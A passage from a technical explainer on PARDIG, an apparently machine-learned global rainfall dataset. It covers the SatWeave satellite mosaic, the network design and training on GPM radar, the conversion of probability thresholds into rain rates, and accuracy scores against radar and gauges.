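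A simpler method would take each point from the nearest satellite. With the same 4 K difference, the temperature would then jump at 106° west, halfway between the two satellites, leaving a visible north-south line on the map. Blending spreads the change over thousands of kilometres, so neighbouring points on a 0.1° grid differ by less than 0.02 K in this example. It also avoids a sharp line where one satellite's view ends, because that satellite's weight has fallen almost to zero there. Avoiding these lines improves the map's appearance and also helps neural networks, which could wrongly treat a sudden drop in temperature as the edge of a cloud.

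### Errors that remain in the mosaic

Blending hides the boundaries between satellites but does not correct the measurements. At high latitudes every geostationary satellite views the Earth at a slant. At 60° north, the latitude of Oslo, the viewing angle is 68° from the vertical even for a satellite due south. The radiation passes through more than two and a half times as much air as on a vertical path, which makes the scene look colder in some infrared channels. Each pixel also covers a longer strip of ground. Beyond about 81° latitude, the curve of the Earth hides the surface. NOAA therefore adds pictures from polar-orbiting satellites, such as Metop-B and NOAA-20, to its Arctic images, which run from 50° north to the pole.

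A slanted view also puts tall clouds in the wrong place, because the satellite records the top of a cloud at the point on the ground behind it. At 60° north, a cloud top 10 km high appears about 25 km too far north, which is more than two steps of SatWeave's grid.

Blending can make this worse in areas between two satellites. On the equator halfway between GOES-East and GOES-West, one satellite puts a 12 km-high cloud top about 9 km too far west and the other puts it about 9 km too far east. Averaging the two images produces two faint copies of the cloud, about 18 km apart. The widest gap in NOAA's current set of five satellites is between Meteosat-9 and Himawari-9. In the middle of that gap, near the Andaman Islands in the Bay of Bengal, the two copies would be more than 30 km apart. If SatWeave's five satellites have the same positions, its images of tall storms are probably least sharp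 there, in a region with very heavy monsoon rain.

PARDIG may be able to correct part of this displacement because it learns from radar measurements at their true positions. For a given satellite, the shift depends only on the cloud's location and height, and the thermal channels indicate the height. Someone who uses SatWeave directly to locate a storm has to correct for the shift separately.

Differences between instrument generations also remain. Over Africa, the 6.20 µm mosaic uses the older Meteosat's wide water-vapour channel, while over America and East Asia it uses narrower channels. The wide channel responds to vapour over a different range of heights, so the same air can have different brightness temperatures in the wide and narrow channels. The published recipe matches channels by wavelength but does not adjust for their width.

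A larger problem is that SatWeave starts in 2016, when most of its channels had no good source over much of the Americas. GOES-16, the first American satellite with the present 16-channel camera, entered service in December 2017, and its western counterpart followed in early 2019. The cameras they replaced had only five channels. Researchers comparing 2016 with 2026 should check which channels contain data before they look for trends.

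Visible and near-infrared channels are dark at night, so they have no useful data for about half of each global image. This affects three of PARDIG's 11 channels, and the 3.83 µm channel loses its sunlight component. NOAA's GeoColor images switch from true colour to infrared at night. The more sensitive Day/Night Band on some polar-orbiting satellites can show clouds by moonlight, according to GINA, a satellite data centre in Alaska, but those satellites can't observe one storm continuously. Rainfall estimates at night have to rely on the infrared channels and other data about the atmosphere.

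### SatWeave compared with other mosaics

PARDIG uses a different version of SatWeave from the public one. It has only 11 channels but provides an image every 30 minutes throughout, on both 0.1° and 0.25° grids.

| Mosaic | Channels | Grid spacing | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public SatWeave | 17 | 0.1° | 30 minutes, then 1 hour from 2026 |
| PARDIG's version of SatWeave | 11 | 0.1° and 0.25° | 30 minutes |
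| Global MetNet's mosaic | 17 or 18 | 0.05° | 30 minutes |
| GridSat-B1 | 3 | 0.07° | 3 hours |
| GMGSI | 4 | About 3 km | 1 hour |

SatWeave's main advantage is its number of channels. The six that PARDIG leaves out could help other researchers, such as those who study thin ice clouds or smoke. But for the reason given above, these channels probably have gaps over Europe, Africa and the Indian Ocean for most of the archive. Meteosat-12, which can supply several of them over Europe and Africa, entered service only in December 2024.

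NOAA's GridSat-B1 is better for long records because it goes back to 1980, 36 years before SatWeave begins. PARDIG-LR uses it for this reason, after reducing its resolution to 0.25°. But GridSat-B1 has only one visible channel (0.6 µm), one water-vapour channel (6.7 µm) and one thermal channel (11.0 µm), so researchers can't use it to pick out thin ice cloud by comparing two thermal channels.

GridSat-B1 also has far fewer images. In any four hours, it has one or two images in each of three channels, or three or six in total, while PARDIG's version of SatWeave has eight in each of 11 channels, or 88 in total. A thunderstorm can form, cause a flood and disappear between one GridSat-B1 image and the next. PARDIG-LR makes up for some of this with passive microwave data, which its near-real-time counterpart doesn't use.

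NOAA's Global Mosaic of Geostationary Satellite Imagery (GMGSI) has finer detail than SatWeave. About 14 of its pixels fit into one SatWeave grid cell at the equator, so it may be more useful for viewing the shape of individual storms. However, it has only four channels and ends at 60° north and south. NOAA publishes its images after two to three hours, while SatWeave images are available after about half an hour in an example that Shalev and colleagues give of PARDIG's operation. Prince-Bieker's *Global Mosaic of Geostationary Images* provides a copy of NOAA's mosaic in Zarr, a file format that lets users load small parts of a large dataset over the internet.

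### Using public SatWeave to reproduce PARDIG

Researchers training their own version of PARDIG can get most of the satellite input from the public SatWeave dataset. For 2016 to 2025, they can select the same 11 channels at the same half-hourly interval. They have to average the data to 0.25° themselves, and because each 0.25° cell is two and a half SatWeave cells wide, their averages may differ slightly from Google's. They also need the atmospheric fields from ECMWF's HRES forecasts, which are not part of SatWeave.

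From 2026, the public images are not enough for PARDIG. It uses eight satellite images taken 30 minutes apart for each hour it processes, and the public archive now has only four of them. Interpolating the missing images would poorly represent fast-growing storms, since a cloud top can rise several kilometres in half an hour. A team could instead train a network on hourly images from the start, but it would be testing a different method. It could also download the original satellite data and build a half-hourly mosaic using Agrawal and colleagues' procedure, but it would have to guess the width of the blending curve.

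This limits checks of the live product more than checks of the research. Shalev and colleagues trained PARDIG-NRT on data from 2016 to 2023 and tested it on data from 2024 and 2025. Half-hourly public images exist for all ten years, so other groups can repeat the training and the tests with nearly the same satellite data.

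## How does PARDIG turn narrow radar strips into a global rain map?

PARDIG's inputs are images from SatWeave and estimates of the atmosphere's temperature, humidity and wind, all of which cover the whole Earth every hour. The rain measurements that PARDIG learns from cover only the narrow strip under the GPM Core Observatory's radar. During training, the network estimates the rain at points inside the strip from these inputs, and the training procedure adjusts it to bring its estimates closer to the radar-based rates. After training, the network needs only the inputs, so Google can apply it anywhere, including places that the radar has not passed over for days.

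Shalev and colleagues call this approach "sparse-to-dense" learning. The radar takes about 250,000 measurements an hour, while PARDIG's four maps for that hour together contain about 26 million points, roughly a hundred for each measurement.

The method assumes that the same clouds in the same kind of air bring the same rain outside the strip as inside it. This is reasonable for most of the world because of the satellite's orbit. The satellite passes over land and sea, and its route doesn't depend on the surface or weather below, whereas people put rain gauges where they live. The satellite also crosses each place at different times of day. Brempong and colleagues give the time between visits as 2.5 days, or more than a thousand visits over PARDIG-NRT's eight years of training data. The assumption is weaker beyond 67° north and south, where the radar takes no measurements and the network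 has to extrapolate.

### The inputs

PARDIG maps rain for one reference time at a time. For a reference time of 12:00, the near-real-time version uses four hourly snapshots of the atmosphere, from 10:00 to 13:00, and eight SatWeave images, taken every half hour from 10:00 to 13:30. The inputs from after the reference time help because a cloud that is still growing at 13:00 was probably at a different stage at 12:00 from one that had vanished by 13:00. Because PARDIG uses these later inputs, it can estimate past rain but can't forecast future rain.

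The snapshots come from ECMWF's HRES forecasts. Each one gives the temperature, humidity, vertical motion and two wind components at 13 pressure levels, plus the height of each level. The lowest level is close to the ground and the highest is about 20 km up. That makes 78 maps per snapshot and 312 for all four. HRES also supplies these data for the surface and the air near it:

- temperature and dew point at 2 m
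- wind at 10 m and 100 m
- air pressure at sea level
- total cloud cover, and the cover of low, medium and high cloud

The network also receives the amount of incoming sunlight, the time of day and the season, along with four fixed maps of land height, land roughness, coastlines and lakes.

These data add information about the air below the cloud tops, which the images mostly miss. Two storms can have equally cold tops, but if the air under one is dry, much of its rain will evaporate on the way down. Wind and terrain data together show where air has to rise over a mountain range, which often produces rain.

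PARDIG-NRT does not use HRES rainfall as an input, so it is not correcting an existing rain estimate. Errors in the HRES atmosphere can still affect the result. For example, if HRES puts a band of moist air 50 km too far east, the network has to rely on the satellite images to locate the rain correctly.

The network receives the images and most of the surface data on both a 0.1° and a 0.25° grid. It receives data for higher levels of the atmosphere only on the 0.25° grid, which is fine enough to show most winds and air masses but too coarse to show individual thunderstorms.

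### The training target

The network learns to predict CORRA's estimate of the precipitation rate nearest the surface. For each reference time, the researchers use the measurements from one hour before to one hour after. In those two hours the satellite completes a little more than one orbit and collects about 500,000 footprints.

Most of these footprints are dry. Oya's training data has 18 dry footprints for every wet one. At that ratio, a two-hour window has only about 26,000 wet footprints, and very few of those show heavy rain.

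PARDIG uses each footprint at its exact position and time. Brempong and colleagues moved the footprints for Oya onto a 5 km grid and matched them with the satellite image from the same scan. A scan can take 10 or 15 minutes. A storm moving at 60 km/h travels 15 km in 15 minutes, or about three footprints, so the match between cloud and rain can be slightly off. PARDIG avoids this error because its network receives the time and position of each measurement.

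### The network

Shalev and colleagues adapted the network from WeatherNext 3, Google DeepMind's forecasting model. PARDIG's version has 16 main layers instead of 32 and makes a single estimate for a given time, while WeatherNext 3 predicts the weather step by step and adds random noise to produce many possible forecasts.

**From the grid to a mesh.** A latitude-longitude grid is awkward for a global network because its points crowd together towards the poles. At 60° north, neighbouring points in a row are half as far apart as at the equator, and at the pole all 3,600 points in the row are in the same place. So PARDIG transfers its data to a mesh of triangles with nearly even spacing.

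The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. Splitting every triangle into four, six times, gives 10 × 4⁶ + 2 = 40,962 corners, called nodes, about 110 km apart. A graph neural network, which passes information along links between points, connects each grid point to the nodes near it. It accounts for the length and direction of each link, and summarises the weather near each node in 512 numbers.

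The network does this transfer with two encoders, one for the 0.1° data and one for the 0.25° data. In the WeatherNext 3 design that PARDIG follows, the network adds the two encoders' outputs at each node, according to Google DeepMind's paper on that model.

**Across the mesh.** The 16 main layers use attention, which updates each node with a weighted mix of information from other nodes. The network calculates the weights from the data, so a node can draw more on a nearby front than on an area of calm weather. In each layer, a node can use information from roughly 3,000 nodes, up to 32 links (about 3,500 km) away. Comparing every node with all 40,962 would need about 13 times as many calculations.

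Information can cross 3,500 km in one layer, so it can reach the opposite side of the Earth in six. Shalev and colleagues use this wide view to show the network the large weather systems around a storm and to avoid the seams that appear when a model processes the map in separate patches. Their main results compare finished products, so they do not show how much of PARDIG's accuracy comes from the wide view.

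**Back to a grid.** Mesh nodes 110 km apart are too coarse to describe a storm 10 km across, so the network combines the mesh information with the fine detail it kept from the original grid. Each grid point receives information from the three corners of the mesh triangle around it. Four convolutional layers then refine the result by mixing each point with its immediate neighbours. Together, the layers bring in information from up to four grid steps away, or about 45 km at the equator. PARDIG-NRT's finished grid has a spacing of 0.1°. The numbers at each point describe the weather there but are not yet rain rates.

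**The output head.** The last part of the network, called the output head, can estimate rain for any place and any time within an hour of the reference time. In simplified form, it calculates:

p(s, Δt) = softmax(MLP[G(s), e(Δt)])

Here s is the place and Δt is the time before or after the reference time. G(s) is a weighted average of the numbers at the four grid points around s, and e(Δt) is Δt in a numerical form the network can use. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network with two hidden layers. It produces 14 scores, one for each range of rain rates, and softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1.

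The output head lets the model train on scattered measurements and still produce a complete map. Suppose the reference time is 12:00 and the radar measured 5 mm of rain an hour at 12:17, at 3.42° south and 60.18° west. In training, the researchers query the head for that place, 17 minutes after the reference time, and compare the predicted probabilities with the measurement. To make a map, they query the head at every point of a regular 0.1° grid.

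They make four such maps for each reference time: 15 minutes before, at the reference time, and 15 and 30 minutes after. The next hour's maps follow without a gap. The head could also produce maps up to an hour either side of the reference time, but its accuracy drops slightly towards the ends of that window. Maps for 30 minutes before and 30 minutes after are almost equally good, and Shalev and colleagues chose the later one because it makes the newest rain map available 15 minutes sooner.

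The design allows output finer than 0.1° and 15 minutes. The researchers could query the head for every kilometre and every minute. But the satellite images are half an hour apart and have a grid spacing of about 11 km, so much of the extra detail would probably be smooth interpolation between the points the network already has.

### Training

Shalev and colleagues trained PARDIG-NRT on GPM data from 2016 to 2023, using Google's TPU v5p chips. Training took 20,000 steps, each with 32 reference times, or 640,000 examples in total. The eight years contain about 70,000 hours, so if every hour served as a reference time, the network was trained on each one about nine times.

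At each step, an optimizer changes the network's internal numbers, or weights, to reduce the error. The researchers used Muon, a recent optimizer, for the large tables of weights and the older Adam for the rest. The learning rate, which scales the size of each change, rose to 0.001 over the first 1,000 steps and then fell gradually to zero.

PARDIG's training starts from random weights and uses only CORRA. This is much simpler than the training of WeatherNext 3, which had ten stages and moved from a coarse grid to a fine one, and simpler than Oya's, which began with IMERG Final.

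PARDIG overfits slightly. For rain of at least 1 mm an hour, its CSI against CORRA averages about 0.51 in the training years and 0.47 in 2024 and 2025, which the researchers kept out of training. They attribute the gap partly to the network memorising some of its training examples. The public maps for 2016 to 2023 come from the same network, so along the radar's old tracks they probably match CORRA better than PARDIG's usual accuracy would suggest. Data from 2024 onward therefore allows a fairer test of PARDIG against GPM.

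### How PARDIG-LR differs

The long-record version uses the same type of network and the same target, but Shalev and colleagues trained it separately, on data from March 2014 to 2023. Its inputs must go back to 1999, so it can't use SatWeave or HRES.

| | PARDIG-NRT | PARDIG-LR |
|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | HRES, at 0.25° and partly 0.1° | ERA5, at 0.25° |
| Geostationary images | SatWeave, 11 channels, every 30 minutes | GridSat-B1, 3 channels, every 3 hours |
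| Microwave sounders | None | 17 channels, in hourly mosaics |
| Extra weather data | None | Five more fields from ERA5 |
| Finest grid inside the network | 0.1° | 0.25° |
| Training period | 2016–2023 | March 2014–2023 |

The microwave sounders fly on American and European polar-orbiting satellites and also measure temperature and moisture at different heights. PARDIG-NRT could benefit from them too, but Shalev and colleagues say that adding them in real time needs more work on the data systems. The WeatherNext 3 paper describes an earlier internal version of PARDIG that did use them, so that description does not exactly match the released PARDIG-NRT.

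The five extra ERA5 fields are surface pressure, sea surface temperature, the total water vapour above each point, the energy available for thunderstorms, and ERA5's own precipitation. The last is already a rain estimate, so PARDIG-LR can inherit its errors, as MSWEP does, but it can learn from the radar when to disregard that estimate.

Like PARDIG-NRT, PARDIG-LR produces maps on a 0.1° grid, but none of PARDIG-LR's inputs is finer than 0.25°, so its maps have more points than the inputs can fully support. For 1999 to 2013, the network also has to apply what it learned from later years, because the GPM satellite was not yet in orbit.

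### Why IMERG is not an input

Using IMERG as an input has the same problem that affected Oya's test. Wherever CORRA has data, IMERG has fresh microwave readings from the same satellite, so it is most accurate at those places and times.

Those are the only places and times in PARDIG's training data. If IMERG were an input, the network would train only on IMERG's most accurate estimates and would learn to rely on them heavily. On a global map for a given hour, about 99% of the points lie outside the radar's strip. IMERG's estimates there may depend on a satellite pass from hours earlier, but the network would rely on them just as heavily.

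Shalev and colleagues found this effect in early experiments, where adding IMERG as an input improved PARDIG's score against GPM data but worsened it against independent measurements. They give no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. But the result means a good score against GPM is not enough to show that a method like PARDIG works elsewhere.

The sounder data in PARDIG-LR don't have the same problem. They come from other satellites, which may or may not have passed recently when the GPM radar takes a measurement. The training examples should therefore include both fresh and missing sounder readings, much as the rest of the map does.

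### Why PARDIG uses no ground radar or gauges

Shalev and colleagues did not use ground radars and gauges as a second training target because their coverage is limited, although in some countries they measure rain continuously. A model trained on them has to extrapolate to climates absent from its training data, as in the SatRain trials. Radar networks also differ in calibration, and a model trained on several of them could learn those differences as if they were weather.

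Google DeepMind met this difficulty with temperature in WeatherNext 3, which learns from weather stations through an output head almost identical to PARDIG's. The team noticed strong biases in areas with few stations, such as the Andes, the Himalayas and parts of the high-latitude oceans. It reduced them by adding artificial stations at 2,000 random locations an hour, with values from ECMWF's ERA5 or HRES. This would work poorly for rain, because the network would learn the errors in ECMWF's rainfall. GPM measures real rain in most of the places that lack ground instruments.

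Leaving ground data out of training also keeps them available for testing. If PARDIG had learned from a country's radar network, a good score against that network would be weak evidence of its accuracy elsewhere. Some information from the ground may still reach PARDIG indirectly, because ECMWF uses a small amount of rain data when it estimates the state of the atmosphere, but probably too little to affect the comparisons much.

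The drawback is that PARDIG learns to estimate precipitation from CORRA alone and cannot correct CORRA's errors. CORRA's radar misses some drizzle and light snow, and PARDIG learns to miss them too. A gauge correction could have reduced such errors in places with many gauges.

### Why PARDIG predicts probabilities

Many networks that estimate a quantity, including Oya's rain-rate network, produce a single number and learn by reducing the squared error. For rain, this method has a known tendency to predict too much light rain and too little heavy rain. Suppose a certain kind of cloud is dry in four cases out of five and brings 10 mm an hour in the fifth. The single number with the smallest squared error is the average, 2 mm an hour, so the network would predict light rain under every such cloud. It would show rain five times as often as it falls and never show the heavy rain.

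PARDIG instead sorts rain rates into 14 ranges, or bins, and estimates the probability of each. This follows MetNet, an earlier Google model for forecasting rain. The boundaries, in millimetres per hour, are 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 1.6, 2.4, 4, 7, 15, 25, 35, 50, 75 and 100. The lowest bin counts as dry, and the top bin includes rates above 100. For the cloud in the example, the network can keep both possibilities by giving the dry bin a probability of 80% and the bin from 7 to 15 mm an hour 20%.

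The measure of error in training is cross-entropy:

L = −ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability that the network gave to the bin with the measured rate. If the radar measured 5 mm an hour and the network gave the bin from 4 to 7 a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. If it gave that bin 0.5, the loss is 0.7. The loss doesn't depend on how the network spread the rest of the probability. It is the same whether the rest all went to the neighbouring bin or to the dry bin, so the network has to learn from the data that some mistakes are closer to the truth than others.

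Oya splits the task between two networks because wet footprints are scarce. PARDIG uses one network and doesn't rebalance the wet and dry examples, so its probabilities of rain are usually low. The researchers allow for this when they convert them into rain rates.

### From probabilities to a rain rate

Most users want one rain rate for each point. To get it, Shalev and colleagues first add up the probabilities of all the bins at or above each boundary. This gives the exceedance probability, the chance that the rate is at least that high:

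Eₖ = pₖ + pₖ₊₁ + … + p₁₃

They then compare each exceedance probability with a fixed threshold, τₖ, and find the highest boundary at which the probability reaches the threshold. If there is none, the point is dry. Otherwise the rate lies between that boundary, bₖ, and the next one up:

r = bₖ + α(bₖ₊₁ − bₖ), with α = (Eₖ − τₖ) / [(Eₖ − τₖ) + (τₖ₊₁ − Eₖ₊₁)]

The top of the fraction is how far the probability exceeds the threshold at the lower boundary, and the last term is how far it falls short of the threshold at the upper boundary. The rate moves from the lower boundary toward the upper one as the excess grows relative to the shortfall.

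Suppose PARDIG-NRT produces these exceedance probabilities for a point under a storm:

| Rate of at least | Exceedance probability | Threshold | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 mm/h | 0.52 | 0.34 | Yes |
| 4 mm/h | 0.40 | 0.34 | Yes |
| 7 mm/h | 0.24 | 0.30 | No |
| 15 mm/h | 0.10 | 0.22 | No |

The highest boundary that reaches its threshold is 4 mm an hour. The probability there is 0.06 above its threshold, and the probability at 7 mm an hour is 0.06 below its threshold. The fraction α is therefore 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.5, and the rate is halfway between 4 and 7, or 5.5 mm an hour.

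If the threshold were 0.5 at every boundary, the highest boundary to meet it would be 2.4 mm an hour. The probability is 0.02 above the threshold there and 0.10 below it at 4 mm an hour, so α is about 0.17 and the estimated rate is about 2.7 mm an hour. This is roughly the median, which the true rate is equally likely to be above or below, and it is less than half of PARDIG's estimate from the same probabilities.

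### Why the thresholds are below 0.5

The median is a sensible estimate for one point, but it gives a poor map. Even under a cloud that looks likely to bring heavy rain, the network seldom assigns heavy rain at a given point a probability above 50%. Using the median, which is equivalent to a probability threshold of 0.5, would therefore remove much of the rain from the map, including most of the heavy rain.

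In a hypothetical set of 100 places, the network gives five a 60% chance of rain, ten a 40% chance and the other 85 a 10% chance. If the probabilities are right, about 15 or 16 places will have rain. A threshold of 0.5 marks only five as wet, while PARDIG-NRT's threshold of 0.32 marks 15. The lower threshold marks about the right number of places as wet, but only about seven of those 15 will have rain. It still produces a better CSI, about 0.30 instead of 0.17, because it catches more than twice as many of the wet places.

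Shalev and colleagues set the thresholds so that each rain rate from 1 to 25 mm an hour appears about as often in PARDIG as in CORRA. They also wanted the two versions of PARDIG to agree with each other.

| Rate of at least (mm/h) | 0.01 to 1.6 | 2.4 | 4 | 7 | 15 | 25 to 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARDIG-NRT | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| PARDIG-LR | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

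PARDIG-LR has lower thresholds, probably because its coarser inputs make its predictions of where rain is less certain. In both versions, the thresholds are lower for heavy rain, which is the hardest to locate.

The researchers kept the thresholds constant below 1 mm an hour and above 25 mm an hour. GPM underestimates drizzle, so matching it at the low end would copy that error, and there are too few measurements at the high end for a reliable match. The thresholds at both ends are therefore rough, and Shalev and colleagues call them "a reasonable first approximation".

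Because the thresholds vary with the rain rate, PARDIG can map a high rate even where the network assigns heavy rain a low probability. Suppose the network assigns a 22% chance to rain between 15 and 25 mm an hour and a 78% chance to no rain. The 22% chance of any rain is below the 32% threshold, which would make the point dry. But the chance of at least 15 mm an hour is also 22%, which just reaches the threshold for that rate. PARDIG uses the highest boundary that qualifies, so it shows 15 mm an hour. At a 21% chance, it would show zero. Such clear-cut cases are probably rare.

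The researchers mention the average and fixed percentiles as alternatives to the thresholds for getting a rate from the probabilities. They leave these, and direct uses of the probabilities, to future work. A flood forecaster might well prefer the probabilities, since a 20% chance of a cloudburst can matter more than the single most suitable rate. But the probabilities apply to each point separately, so they do not give the chance that heavy rain falls on a whole river basin at once, which depends on how the rain at neighbouring points varies together.

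### The cap at 75 mm an hour

PARDIG never shows a rate above 75 mm an hour, because the formula would need a higher boundary with its own threshold, and there is none. If the probability of at least 75 mm an hour reaches 0.16, the researchers set the rate to 75. They note that estimates for a single point are not very accurate at such rates anyway.

The cap matters most for short, intense storms. If 120 mm an hour falls for half an hour and 20 mm an hour for the next half hour, the total is 70 mm. Even if PARDIG places the storm perfectly, it can show at most 75 mm an hour for the first half hour, which gives 47.5 mm in total. In studies of record cloudbursts, a PARDIG value of 75 is best read as "75 or more".

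## How accurate is PARDIG against ground radar and rain gauges?

PARDIG-NRT locates hourly rain more accurately than five established datasets in the United States, Europe and Japan, and its relative lead is largest for heavy rain. But it still misses most of the places where a cloudburst occurs. Shalev and colleagues found this by comparing PARDIG with three radar networks and 36,678 rain gauges.

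### The reference measurements

The three radar datasets all combine radar with gauge readings. MRMS covers the contiguous United States, and JMA Radar-AMeDAS covers Japan. EURADCLIM, which the Dutch weather service KNMI produces, covers much of Europe. When the researchers ran their tests, its data went up to December 2023. The main comparison runs from 2016 to 2023, the years all the datasets cover.

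The researchers compared hourly totals because several of the competing datasets don't provide data at shorter intervals. For PARDIG, they averaged the four rain rates in each hour. They later found that also including the rate at the start of the hour gives modestly better scores, so the published scores may be slightly too low.

The original radar maps have a grid spacing of 1 to 2 km. To save computing time, the team kept only points about 4 to 6 km apart and interpolated each dataset to those points. They also left out parts of the United States where the radar data are poor.

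This method probably gives PARDIG a small advantage in heavy rain. Each point keeps the radar's value for a patch 1 or 2 km wide, while IMERG and MSWEP give values for cells about 11 km wide and ERA5 for cells about 28 km wide. If 30 mm falls on one small patch and much less around it, the average for a large cell might be 12 mm, so a dataset with the correct average would still miss the 30 mm. PARDIG was trained on footprints 5 km across, so its estimates are closer in scale to the radar points.

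The gauge data cover 2018 to 2023 and come from Synoptic, a company that collects readings from national weather services and amateur weather stations. Shalev and colleagues started with 46,298 stations and removed about a fifth of them in five steps.

| Requirement | Stations left |
|---|---|
| Valid coordinates | 46,298 |
| At least 50 hours with 1 mm or more, and 50 with less | 37,718 |
| On land or within about 10 km of it | 37,674 |
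| One set of readings per location | 37,485 |
| At least 750 hours of data | 37,009 |
| No more than half of the hours with 1 mm or more | 36,678 |

Most of the removed stations had too few wet or dry hours. Desert gauges can easily fail that requirement, so we can learn little from the results about very dry places. The last step removes gauges that report mainly when it rains.

None of the steps depends on how well a gauge agrees with PARDIG or any other dataset, so the selection could not favour PARDIG in that way. But the steps also don't check whether a gauge measures correctly, so an amateur's gauge half blocked by leaves could pass them all.

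### The Critical Success Index

The main score is the Critical Success Index (CSI), which is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms. Brempong and colleagues also used CSI for Oya.

For every 100 times a radar point in the United States showed at least 1 mm in an hour, PARDIG-NRT also showed at least 1 mm 63 times and missed the other 37. It added about 31 false alarms, where it showed at least 1 mm and the radar showed less. Its CSI at this threshold is therefore 63 / (63 + 37 + 31), or 0.48.

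The same calculation for other datasets, using the shares of hits and false alarms that Shalev and colleagues published, shows where PARDIG's lead comes from:

| Per 100 wet cells in the US | Hits | Misses | False alarms | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARDIG-NRT | 63 | 37 | 31 | 0.48 |
| MSWEP-GC | 61 | 39 | 42 | 0.43 |
| IMERG Final | 56 | 44 | 48 | 0.38 |
| ERA5 | 45 | 55 | 62 | 0.28 |

MSWEP-GC, the gauge-corrected version of MSWEP, detects almost as much of the rain as PARDIG does. PARDIG's advantage comes mostly from fewer false alarms.

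Leaving out cells correctly marked dry matters because most cells are dry. If it rained in only 5% of cells, a map showing no rain would be right about the other 95%, but its CSI would be 0.

With a CSI threshold of 1 mm, an estimate of 0.9 mm counts as a miss if the radar measured 1.1 mm, but an estimate of 30 mm counts as a hit. Researchers therefore calculate CSI at several thresholds. If a dataset puts a shower in slightly the wrong place, the error counts twice, as a miss where the rain fell and a false alarm where it didn't. Rare events are also harder to match than common ones, so a lower score in Europe than in Japan may be due more to the weather than to the dataset. CSI is most useful for comparing datasets in the same place at the same threshold.

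Shalev and colleagues also report F1 scores, and PARDIG-NRT ranks first on these everywhere too. This is not separate evidence, because F1 equals 2 × CSI / (1 + CSI) and so always ranks datasets in the same order as CSI.

### Results against radar

PARDIG-NRT has the highest CSI in all three regions at every threshold the researchers list, from 0.2 to 50 mm an hour. The table gives the scores at three of these thresholds.

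| Region and threshold | PARDIG-NRT | PARDIG-LR | IMERG Final | MSWEP-GC | ERA5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1 mm/h | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| US, 4 mm/h | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| US, 25 mm/h | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Europe, 1 mm/h | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Europe, 4 mm/h | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Europe, 25 mm/h | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
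| Japan, 1 mm/h | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Japan, 4 mm/h | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Japan, 25 mm/h | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The other two competitors do not change the overall result. IMERG Early scores slightly below IMERG Final, and HRES does a little better than ERA5, scoring 0.30 at 1 mm an hour over the United States.

At 1 mm an hour, PARDIG-NRT also beat each of its five competitors in every region, in every year for which both had data. Shalev and colleagues ran paired t-tests, which compare the average yearly lead with how much it varies from year to year. Over the United States, PARDIG-NRT's lead over MSWEP-GC averaged 0.056 across nine years, with a standard deviation of 0.013. Chance variation between years would produce a lead this consistent less than once in 1,000 times, and the same is true of every other comparison. The tests do not show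 whether PARDIG would also lead in regions without radar.

MSWEP's developers trained it partly on American and European radar data, which gave it an advantage in two of the three regions. At 1 mm an hour, it beats IMERG Final by 0.05 over the United States, but by only 0.02 over Europe and 0.01 over Japan, so the training data may explain part of its good American result. PARDIG-NRT's lead over MSWEP-GC is largest in Japan, at 0.13.

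All the datasets do worse over Europe than over the other two regions. This could mean that EURADCLIM is a less accurate reference, but PARDIG also scores lower over Europe against the GPM satellite. Shalev and colleagues suggest that European rain may be harder to estimate.

PARDIG-NRT has become more accurate over the United States since 2016. At 1 mm an hour, PARDIG-LR scored higher in 2016 and 2017 despite its coarser inputs, but PARDIG-NRT has scored higher since 2018. For rain of at least 15 mm an hour, PARDIG-NRT's CSI rose from about 0.16 in 2016 to about 0.24 or 0.25 in 2024 and 2025, while PARDIG-LR's stayed flat until it ended in 2023. Shalev and colleagues think better images from the American GOES satellites may be the reason. GOES-16 entered service in December 2017, just before PARDIG-NRT began to score higher at 1 mm an hour. The averages for 2016 to 2023 therefore probably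 understate how well PARDIG-NRT now detects heavy rain there.

These tests measure whether a dataset puts enough rain in the right place and hour, but not errors in the total amount. Shalev and colleagues publish no average error in millimetres against the radars or gauges, and no Kling-Gupta Efficiency, the score that MSWEP's developers used. A hydrologist who needs the volume of water in a river basin can't use the CSI to work out how far off that volume is likely to be. PARDIG-NRT's global average is 0.108 mm an hour, about 5% below IMERG Final's and 11% below MSWEP-GC's, but the comparison doesn't show which is right.

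### Rain of 25 mm an hour or more

PARDIG-NRT's score of 0.12 for very heavy rain over the United States is the best of any dataset in the comparison, but still low. Out of every 100 cells where the radar showed at least 25 mm in an hour, PARDIG-NRT also showed at least 25 mm in only 20. It showed that much rain in about 63 other cells where the radar did not, so about three quarters of the cells it marked were false alarms. At 50 mm an hour, the score falls to 0.03.

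The estimates are still far better than random guesses. If one cell in 1,000 had such heavy rain, a map that placed the right number of heavy cells at random would have a CSI of about 0.0005. Some of the errors are small, such as an estimate of 22 mm where 26 mm fell, or a storm placed one cell away from its true location.

To allow for storms in slightly the wrong place, the researchers used the Fractions Skill Score (FSS). It compares the share of cells above the threshold within a square, instead of matching the cells one by one:

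FSS = 1 − Σ(fₚ − fₒ)² / Σ(fₚ² + fₒ²)

Here fₚ is the share of the square where the dataset exceeds the threshold, fₒ is the share where the radar does, and the sums run over all the squares. For a single square where the radar showed very heavy rain in 10% of the area and the dataset showed it in 5%, the score would be 0.8, regardless of where in the square the rain was. A score of about 0.5 is a common rough standard for a useful estimate.

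With squares about 100 km wide and a threshold of 25 mm an hour, PARDIG-NRT scores 0.51 over the United States, compared with 0.26 for MSWEP-GC and 0.13 for IMERG Final. PARDIG is therefore much better at identifying the area of a cloudburst than the exact cell. It still leads when position errors count for less, so its lead does not come only from placing storms a few kilometres more accurately.

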